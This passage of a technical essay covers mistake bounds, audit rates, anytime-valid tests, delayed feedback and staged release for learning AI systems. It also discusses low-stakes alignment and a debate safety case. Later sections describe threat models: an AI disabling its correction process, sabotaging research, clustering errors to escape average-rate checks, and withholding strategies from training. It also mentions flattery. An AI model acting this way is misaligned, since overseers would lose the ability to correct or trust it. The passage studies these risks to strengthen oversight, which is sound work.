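The proof uses *M* only to divide δ among the versions. If *M* is unknown, the developer can give each version a smaller share than the one before, such as 6δ/(π²*i*²) for the *i*-th version. These shares add up to at most δ, however many versions there are. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) uses this schedule to spread an error probability over growing sample sizes, and *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) similarly divides one error budget among an unlimited number of edits to an AI agent.

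With *p* = 1% and δ = 0.05, the first version needs 350 clean tasks, the version after 30 mistakes needs 1,037, and the version after 80 needs 1,229. This test remains valid even if realizability fails and the AI has no finite mistake bound, but the developer then loses the assurance that some version will eventually pass.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tracks kinds of failure instead of versions. A failure counts as a new kind if the remedies for earlier failures would not address it. The aim is to certify a system once new kinds of failure are improbable enough. This method also assumes that test inputs are independent and that deployment inputs come from a fixed distribution.

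### Testing a fixed system

If the AI does not change during the test, there is only one version, so the formula becomes ln(1/δ)/*p*. With δ = 0.05 this is about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A run of 300 tasks without a mistake supports a mistake rate below 1%.

This shorter test is not valid for an AI that is still learning. Suppose 80 successive versions each err on slightly more than 1% of tasks. Each has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without an error, so the probability that at least one passes by luck is about 98%. The other 439 tasks in the stopping rule guard against such lucky passes.

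A test that allows no mistakes also rejects many good systems. A system with a mistake rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore recommends limiting the chances of both approving a bad system and rejecting a good one when the true mistake rate is probably about half the permitted rate. For a permitted rate of 1%, a test of about 2,550 tasks that allows up to 17 mistakes has a 5% chance of approving a system at the limit and a 10% chance of rejecting one at half the limit. Collecting that many reviewed cases takes a lot of time, and the cases a developer already has often come from a different distribution.

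These tests fix the number of tasks in advance, but developers usually watch the results as they arrive. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) explains that standard p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees if someone keeps checking and stops when the result looks good. An e-process avoids this problem. It works like a gambler's balance that starts at 1 and cannot grow on average if the hypothesis under test is true.

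Suppose the hypothesis is that the mistake rate is at least 1%. The developer multiplies the balance by 0.995/0.99 after each correct task, a gain of about 0.5%, and halves it after each mistake. Each factor is the probability of that result at a 0.5% mistake rate divided by its probability at a 1% rate. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) states Ville's inequality: if the hypothesis is true, the probability that the balance ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 0.05, the developer can check after every task and end review when the balance reaches 20.

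A perfect record reaches 20 after 595 tasks, and each mistake adds about 138 tasks. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% needs about 1,940 tasks on average, fewer than the fixed test requires, and one unlucky mistake no longer makes the developer start over.

### Auditing some of the tasks

Instead of ending review, a developer can audit a random share of tasks, *a*, and keep doing so. The AI updates only when an audit finds a mistake. If the decision to audit is independent of the task and the AI's action, each mistake has probability *a* of being audited, so there are on average (1 − *a*)/*a* unaudited mistakes for each audited one. The mistake bound limits the audited ones to *M*, which gives

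expected unaudited mistakes ≤ *M* · (1/*a* − 1).

Helmbold and Panizza prove this for halving, where *M* is log₂ *N*. The same argument works for any learner that has a mistake bound and updates only on audited mistakes. If the reviewer sees audited actions before they take effect, audited mistakes cause no harm.

| Audit rate | Audits per million tasks | Unaudited mistakes, halving (*M* = 10) | Unaudited mistakes, centroid (*M* = 80) |
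|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500,000 | 10 | 80 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 90 | 720 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 7,920 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,990 | 79,920 |

The limits hold for any number of tasks, even if an opponent chooses the tasks, provided the opponent does not know which ones will be audited. An assistant audited on 10% of trips makes at most 27 expected unaudited mistakes about overnight flights after the traveller moves abroad, whenever the move happens. Total loss is similarly limited. With 100 considerations, auditing only 10% of tasks raises the revocable metric's limit from 128 to an expected 1,275.

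The guarantee holds only if the audit rate stays above a fixed minimum. If a developer keeps halving the rate and the total number of audits stays finite, an opponent can save the unfamiliar tasks until the audits have almost stopped. Helmbold and Panizza show that if a majority-following learner makes at most *L* audits on average over *T* tasks, and *L* is no more than a third of the number of candidates, an opponent can force at least 2*T*/(9*L*) expected mistakes. With 100 audits in a million tasks, that is at least 2,222 expected mistakes.

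Audits can focus on the most informative tasks. Helmbold and Panizza's learner skips tasks on which all the candidates agree, so each audit eliminates at least one candidate, and 1,024 candidates never require more than 1,023 audits. Auditing more often when the candidates are evenly divided reduces the number further. However, the learner can find out that all the candidates are wrong only if it also audits a few of the tasks on which they agree. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) studies a system that decides at each step whether to accept an AI's output or call an expert, including when the AI changes over time. Its methods kept errors under control with less expert review than the baselines.

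#### When no candidate is perfect

Audits are less effective if every candidate is sometimes wrong. The standard goal is then low regret against the best candidate. According to *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019), an AI that has *K* candidates and sees *n* of *T* outcomes has a worst-case regret of at least order *T* · √(log *K*/*n*), scaled by how much the losses vary. Ignoring constants and that scaling, the bound for 1,024 candidates and a million tasks is about 8,300 with 100,000 audits and about 263,000, or 0.26 per task, with 100 audits.

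Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004) prove that average regret can approach zero even if the number of audits grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of tasks. This result concerns only the long-run average, and total regret can still become very large, so it does not by itself justify stopping almost all review.

Reviewing an action before it happens helps more than checking it afterwards. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), on some tasks the AI can ask for the best action before it acts. It can do better on those tasks than the best candidate, which offsets some of its losses on other tasks. With *k* queries, the regret is at most of order *T*² · log *K*/*k*², or about 700 for 100,000 queries in a million tasks, again ignoring constants.

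#### Estimating the mistake rate from audits

Many developers also have an automated judge, often another language model, that checks every task. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) combines the judge's predictions with human audits. Let *m* be the predicted probability of a mistake on a task, and let *Y* be 1 if there was a mistake and 0 otherwise. Each unaudited task contributes *m* to the estimate. An audited task contributes *m* + (*Y* − *m*)/*a*, where *a* is the probability that the developer would audit it. The average over all tasks is an unbiased estimate of the mistake rate, even if the judge's predictions are wrong.

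Suppose the judge finds no mistakes in 1,000 tasks, but audits of a random 10% find three. Each counts as ten, so the estimate is 30 mistakes, or a rate of 3%. The audit probability can vary between tasks, but the developer must know it, and it must be above zero for every task. If reviewers look only at tasks that the judge has flagged, no calculation can estimate how many mistakes it missed.

Audits can also show when to restore full review. To test the hypothesis that the mistake rate is at most 1%, the developer can start with a balance of 1, double it after each audited mistake, and multiply it by 0.98/0.99 after each audited task that was correct. Five mistakes in the first 50 audits bring the balance above 20, which is strong evidence against the hypothesis. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends this kind of test to auditors who search for difficult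 cases and stop whenever they like. Its conclusions about failures remain valid however the auditor chooses the cases, but finding no failures means little if the auditor is weak.

### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

Even if a reward model predicts people's judgements almost perfectly on held-out data, that does not show that an AI trained to maximise its scores needs little supervision. Training changes which actions the AI takes, and the reward model may be less accurate on those actions than on the held-out data.

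Suppose a reward model scores 999 of 1,000 itineraries correctly but rates the worst one as the best. If the test data contain all the itineraries equally often, the model's average error is at most 0.1% of the reward range. But an assistant that maximises the score books the worst itinerary every time, so its regret is as large as possible.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) calls this error-regret mismatch. It shows that a reward model with an average error of at most η on its training distribution can still lead to a policy with high regret if some bad policy uses only situations and actions whose combined probability in the training data is below η. The reward model can overrate all of them without exceeding the permitted error, and the optimised policy will then favour them.

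If the training data give every possible action some probability, a small enough error guarantees low regret, but the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest action. If the rarest action in a single choice makes up one in a million training examples, keeping regret below 10% of the possible range could require an average error below about 7 × 10⁻⁸ of the reward range. Fluri and colleagues show that this error threshold is within a factor of √2 of the best possible.

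More varied data may not solve the problem. For example, a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests could answer them in many styles, such as in different languages or with a cat emoji in place of every space. If there are 100 harmful styles that do not overlap, at least one must make up 1% or less of the training data, whatever the developer collects. A reward model that overrates this style can still have an average error of 1%.

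RLHF usually penalises the AI for moving too far from its original model, but Fluri and colleagues prove that this penalty does not always keep the AI away from rare actions. If the original model gives some harmful answers with very low probability, they hardly appear in the comparisons. The reward model can then badly overrate them with almost no loss of accuracy, and the reward can outweigh the penalty.

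These worst-case results concern which reward models could exist and do not show how often training produces them. Fluri and colleagues note that deep learning often does better than worst-case theory predicts, and they do not establish how many real failures have this cause.

The stopping rule and the audits avoid the gap by testing the actions that the AI chooses. An overrated itinerary shows up as soon as the assistant starts booking it, even if it barely appeared in the reward model's test data. But if the developer trains the assistant further against the same reward model, its choices may shift to actions that nobody has reviewed, so the new version needs its own run of clean tasks.

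## Staged release and the number of decisions made before a correction

Most of the bounds so far assume that any correction arrives before the next task. But a deployed model may serve thousands of people between updates, and every decision in that time comes from the same version, with the same faults.

Delay matters only for decisions that depend on the same unknown preferences. An assistant that keeps separate notes on each traveller can correct one traveller's notes immediately. But suppose a large company's assistant books every employee's trips under one travel policy. It has to learn the weights behind that policy, and the developer updates it after every *N* bookings.

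### Mistakes multiply

Take a learner that has a mistake bound of *M* and changes only after a mistake. If the last *N* decisions include any mistakes, the developer gives the learner one of them and discards the rest. The current version really made that mistake, so it counts towards *M*, and at most *M* batches can contain a mistake. Each batch contains at most *N*, so

number of mistakes ≤ *N* · *M*.

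For the centroid method with ten considerations and a tolerance of 0.1, *M* is 80. The limit is 800 mistakes if *N* is 10 and 800,000 if *N* is 10,000.

Using all the corrections would not help in the worst case, because an opponent can make the tasks in a batch identical. In the overnight-flight construction, the opponent could force 30 mistakes on any deterministic learner. Repeating each of those tasks 10,000 times forces 300,000 mistakes on an AI that treats identical requests alike. An AI that gave half the travellers one answer and half the other would still make 150,000 mistakes.

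Delay does much less harm if tasks come independently from one distribution. Suppose each correction arrives *N* decisions late, and reviewers can also judge what a newer version would have done on an old task. The AI then handles each task with the version it would have used *N* tasks earlier had there been no delay. That version is equally likely to err on either task, so the delay adds at most *N* expected mistakes. The limit on expected mistakes is *N* + *M*, or 10,080 instead of 800,000. *On-Line Learning with Delayed Label Feedback* (Mesterharm, 2005) gives separate methods for converting mistake bounds with and without the assumption of independent tasks.

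### Delay and total loss

The standard regret theorem for delayed feedback uses several copies of the learner. If feedback is always *N* − 1 tasks late, *N* copies can take turns, and each receives its feedback before its next task. If one copy's regret over *T* tasks is at most *f*(*T*), the total regret of the *N* copies over *T* tasks is at most *N* · *f*(*T*/*N*). Weinberger and Ordentlich proved this in 2002 for learners that see the full outcome of each task. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) extends it to varying delays and less informative feedback by adding a copy whenever all the existing ones are waiting for feedback.

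Delay raises a bound of order √*T* to √(*NT*), an increase by a factor of only √*N*, while a horizon-free bound grows by a factor of *N*. With 100 considerations and *N* = 10,000, the revocable metric's limit rises from 128 to about 1.3 million. Gradient descent's limit for a million tasks rises from 2,000 to 200,000. With this delay, gradient descent has the lower limit for the first 41 million tasks.

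The developer can use a single copy of the revocable metric instead of 10,000. If that copy learns from one randomly chosen task per batch, the limit on its expected loss is the same. Under any method, the worst-case expected loss grows at least in proportion to *N*, because an opponent can repeat each coin-toss task *N* times before any feedback arrives. Every learner then has an expected loss of at least *N*√*d*, which is 100,000 in this example.

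These limits can be too pessimistic when some feedback arrives faster than the rest. *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, by Quanrud and Khashabi, shows that if ordinary gradient descent is applied as feedback arrives, its regret is of order √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. If the complaint about each of a million bookings arrives 10,000 bookings late, √*D* is 100,000. If only 1% of the complaints are that late and the rest are immediate, √*D* is about 10,000.

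*A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) obtains the same rate without knowing the delays in advance. Its method can also skip feedback that takes too long to arrive. If a hundred complaints each arrive 500,000 bookings late, using them would add about 7,000 to the bound, ignoring constants, while skipping them adds 100.

Joulani and colleagues found that delay adds to regret instead of multiplying it when outcomes are independent draws from one distribution. For *T* tasks and a delay of τ tasks, *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) compares a regret rate of √(τ*T*) when an adversary orders the tasks with a rate of √*T* + τ when the tasks are random. For a million tasks and a delay of 10,000, these are 100,000 and 11,000. The paper also studies an adversary whose sequence is shuffled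 within short windows. According to *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2025), the same contrast holds when the learner sees only the result of its own choice.

### Increasing *N* in stages

A staged release starts with a small *N* and increases it as long as no mistakes are found. Suppose the company's assistant makes bookings in batches of 10, then 100, then 1,000, then 10,000, with a full review after each batch. If a review finds a mistake, the assistant is updated and returns to batches of 10.

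Staged release works very well if all the tasks come independently from one distribution. A version that errs on a share *p* of tasks gets through a batch of *n* without a mistake with probability about e^(−*pn*). The next batch is ten times larger and would contain 10*pn* mistakes on average. Accounting for the chance that the version gets that far, the expected number of mistakes in the next batch is about 10*pn* · e^(−*pn*), which is never more than 10/e, or about 3.7. This number stays small because very bad versions usually fail early and very good ones make few mistakes later. Over all the stages, each version makes at most ten mistakes on average before the developer replaces it. Since at most 80 versions make mistakes, the expected total is at most 800, even though the assistant eventually makes 10,000 bookings between reviews.

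Staged release does not improve the worst case. An opponent can send familiar domestic trips through the first three stages, then request overnight flights for all 10,000 bookings in the fourth. If the system returns to batches of 10 after the failure, the opponent can send another 1,110 familiar trips and do it again. Over 80 failures, the limit is still 800,000.

This can happen without malice if a new kind of task appears only after a wider release. A cheap hotel has room for ten travellers sent by the assistant, but not for 10,000. Airlines have little reason to design fares around an assistant with ten users. A launch in a new country can also bring requests that never came up in the trial.

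The developer can change the release rule to limit each batch to 1% of the number of decisions since the last mistake, with a minimum batch of 10. Even against an opponent, mistakes can then never exceed 1% of all decisions plus 800. A batch of 10,000 would first require a million decisions without a mistake.

If requests can wait, the developer can also collect 10,000 of them, put them in random order and release them in the same four steps, with a review after each. When a step contains a mistake, the developer updates the assistant and returns the remaining requests to the next batch. An opponent who chooses the requests but not their order cannot save the unfamiliar ones for last, so each version again makes at most ten mistakes in expectation.

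| Release rule | Limit on mistakes (*M* = 80) | Assumption about tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Review after every decision | 80 | None |
| Review every 10 decisions | 800 | None |
| Review every 10,000 decisions | 800,000 | None |
| Stages from 10 to 10,000 | 800,000 | None |
| Stages from 10 to 10,000 | 800 expected | Independent draws from one distribution |
| Stages within each batch of 10,000 | 800 expected | Opponent cannot control the order |

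Random ordering works better for next month's bookings than for a live conversation. It also cannot reveal harm that appears only after all the decisions take effect, such as a full hotel.

### What to record at each stage

The limit on total loss is the product of three numbers: the mistakes that may remain, the decisions per batch, and the largest loss from one decision, ρ. If the developer can accept a total loss of *L*, and *m* mistakes may remain, then

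*N* ≤ *L* / (*m* · ρ).

Suppose the company can accept a loss of $1 million, 50 mistakes may remain, and a bad booking costs at most $500. Then *N* can be at most 40. If the assistant can also sign a $50,000 group contract, the formula gives an *N* of 0.4, so a person has to approve each decision before it takes effect. A $500 spending limit would bring the maximum *N* back to 40 without any improvement in the model.

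A stage without errors does not show how large a loss a later error could cause. The record of each stage should therefore include the largest loss that the assistant's permissions allow, as well as the largest loss so far.

The developer also needs to record each correction, the version that made the mistake and how long the correction took. The number of corrections determines how many mistakes may remain. Ryabchenko and colleagues show that total delay equals the sum, over all decisions, of the number of earlier decisions still awaiting feedback, so it is easy to measure. A growing backlog means the effective *N* is rising, even if the developer has not widened the release.

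Finally, the record should list the kinds of task it covers, and count only tasks where the relevant consideration could have changed the decision. The developer can then set a separate *N* for each kind, so that the first trips abroad go out in batches of 10 even if domestic trips go out in batches of 10,000. This prevents the worst case above only if the developer can recognise a new kind of task when it arrives, which can be very difficult (see "Errors that cannot be undone, and asking a human first").

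### The low-stakes argument

Christiano (2021) argues in *Low-Stakes Alignment* that a regret bound is enough for safety when any small group of decisions has little effect. If the tasks change, the AI may perform badly for a while, but the developer can keep retraining it on the new ones. As long as nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, the total harm done while it adapts is small. The main remaining problem is to find a good training objective.

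The formal version compares the AI with an aligned model, meaning one that acts as people want. Let U_t(*y*) be the expected value of the future if the AI takes action *y* on task *t* and an aligned model makes every later decision. Let *y*ₜ be the AI's action and *z*ₜ the action the aligned model would take. After the AI acts on task *t*, the expected value is U_t(*y*ₜ). This equals U_(t+1)(*z*ₜ₊₁), because U_t already assumes aligned decisions from then on. The intermediate values therefore cancel, and the total shortfall is

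Σ [U_t(*z*ₜ) − U_t(*y*ₜ)].

Each term includes the later consequences of one action. In the earlier example of a traveller stranded at midnight, the term for the booking includes the harm it caused.

Christiano's goal is a total shortfall of order ρ*k*√*T*, where ρ is the largest possible difference in value between two actions, *k* is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and *T* is the number of tasks. The shortfall can never exceed ρ*T*, so this bound is informative only if *k* is below √*T*, ignoring constants. With a million tasks, the developer would have to retrain at least every 1,000 decisions. For convex losses, the delay theorems improve the rate to ρ√(*kT*), which is informative for any *k* below *T*.

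Nobody has proved either rate for neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, has a √*T* guarantee for convex losses, but neural network losses are not convex. Christiano expects similar behaviour in practice and suggests comparing the AI with the best model that training can find. People also cannot calculate U_t exactly, because some consequences take years to appear.

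Critics on the forums where this argument developed raised several objections, including that errors in separate decisions may be correlated. The product *N* · ρ already allows for every decision in a batch being wrong, but ρ has to stay small even after a long series of bad decisions. A single sale of shares normally has almost no effect, but after thousands of similar sales, one more could set off a crash. The definition covers this case, because U_t depends on the state of the world at the time, but a developer who measured ρ only in normal conditions would underestimate it.

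Another objection is that AI systems may act much faster than people can correct them. Because *k* is the number of decisions made before a correction, an AI that becomes 100 times faster but is still retrained weekly has a *k* 100 times larger. An AI might also respond to an unfamiliar situation by disabling the process that would have corrected it. Christiano's low-stakes assumption excludes this, because it requires that no AI can quickly corrupt its own training or seize control of resources.

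Some commenters doubted that retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar tasks. With retraining, the AI no longer has to handle them well at first, but reviewers still have to judge its actions correctly. In the GPT-4o episode, frequent feedback would not have helped if users kept rewarding flattery. Christiano accepts that harm could build up through thousands of small changes that nobody understands. A later commenter considered existing techniques good enough to call low-stakes alignment solved, but did not expect anything close to a formal proof.

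The argument justifies giving an AI more freedom when a developer can limit ρ directly, for example by capping spending or restricting the AI to reversible actions. It is much weaker when the only evidence for low stakes is that nothing has gone badly wrong yet.

### Continued training in a debate safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example with false results.

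The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre before the next run. A separate copy of the agent, which cannot run code, answers researchers' questions.

Developers train the agent through debate. One AI argues for an answer, another looks for flaws, and a human or simulated human judge decides the parts they still dispute. This training continues during deployment, when the developers use debates to evaluate every action and retrain the model every *k* steps. A checker model then runs several debates on the finished paper, and the developers use it only if it passes all of them.

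The safety case needs four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, good play makes it mostly honest, its error rate stays low during deployment, and the remaining errors cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. Continued training supports the third claim. The resulting regret bound is of order

ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*,

where ε′ is the share of cases in which a well-trained agent still gives a wrong answer. More frequent retraining reduces only the first term. With *k* = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the two terms are equal after a million decisions, and from then on the errors that debate leaves uncorrected dominate.

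For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a paper. Suppose it takes 30, and each run contains 1,000 actions with an average error rate of 1%. If errors were independent, 30 in one run would be extremely unlikely. But an AI that concentrated its errors could reach 30 in a third of its runs without raising the average. The error rate therefore has to hold within each run, not just across the deployment. Continued training might also make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions.

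Several parts of the argument remain unproved. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to show that the agent explored all the high-reward strategies in training, instead of avoiding some so that training would not reinforce them. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest requirements to meet, because the judges' systematic errors would not average out. The proof that debate finds the truth also requires that small changes in the debaters' probability estimates do not alter the result. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

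In high-stakes settings the third and fourth claims fail, because the AI can take a harmful action before the next round of training. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar training to proposed actions before the AI carries them out, but they have not shown that this would be enough.

### Company policies and medical devices

Buhl and colleagues report that Google DeepMind has committed to producing safety cases, and Anthropic and OpenAI to producing similar documents, for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds. For release decisions, the companies' policies from 2024 and 2025 rely on tests for dangerous capabilities, attempts by experts to defeat the safeguards, and monitoring after release. None of the policies uses a mistake bound or a regret bound.

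This is reasonable for many of the risks they cover. A mistake bound is little use for deciding whether a model could help someone build a weapon, since even one success might be unacceptable. The bounds are more relevant to everyday behaviour, which companies often test in limited trials. Starting with fewer users limits harm only if the harm shows up in their feedback, and it did not in OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update.

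*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises research on alignment safety cases for giving too little attention to a system's whole life. Developers tend to write the safety case after building the system, to justify deploying it, whereas other safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. One way to extend the safety case beyond launch would be to count the decisions the system makes before each correction.

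A manufacturer of an AI-enabled medical device can already submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

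As in the tests of a fixed system described earlier, the evidence is statistical. The manufacturer tests each new version on suitable data against performance criteria set in advance. The process does not require a mistake bound or a regret bound, and it does not assume that the model will learn from its errors in use. A device that reads 10,000 scans a month and receives an update every three months makes 30,000 decisions before a correction, so most of the protection has to come from testing before release and from the doctors who check the device's results.
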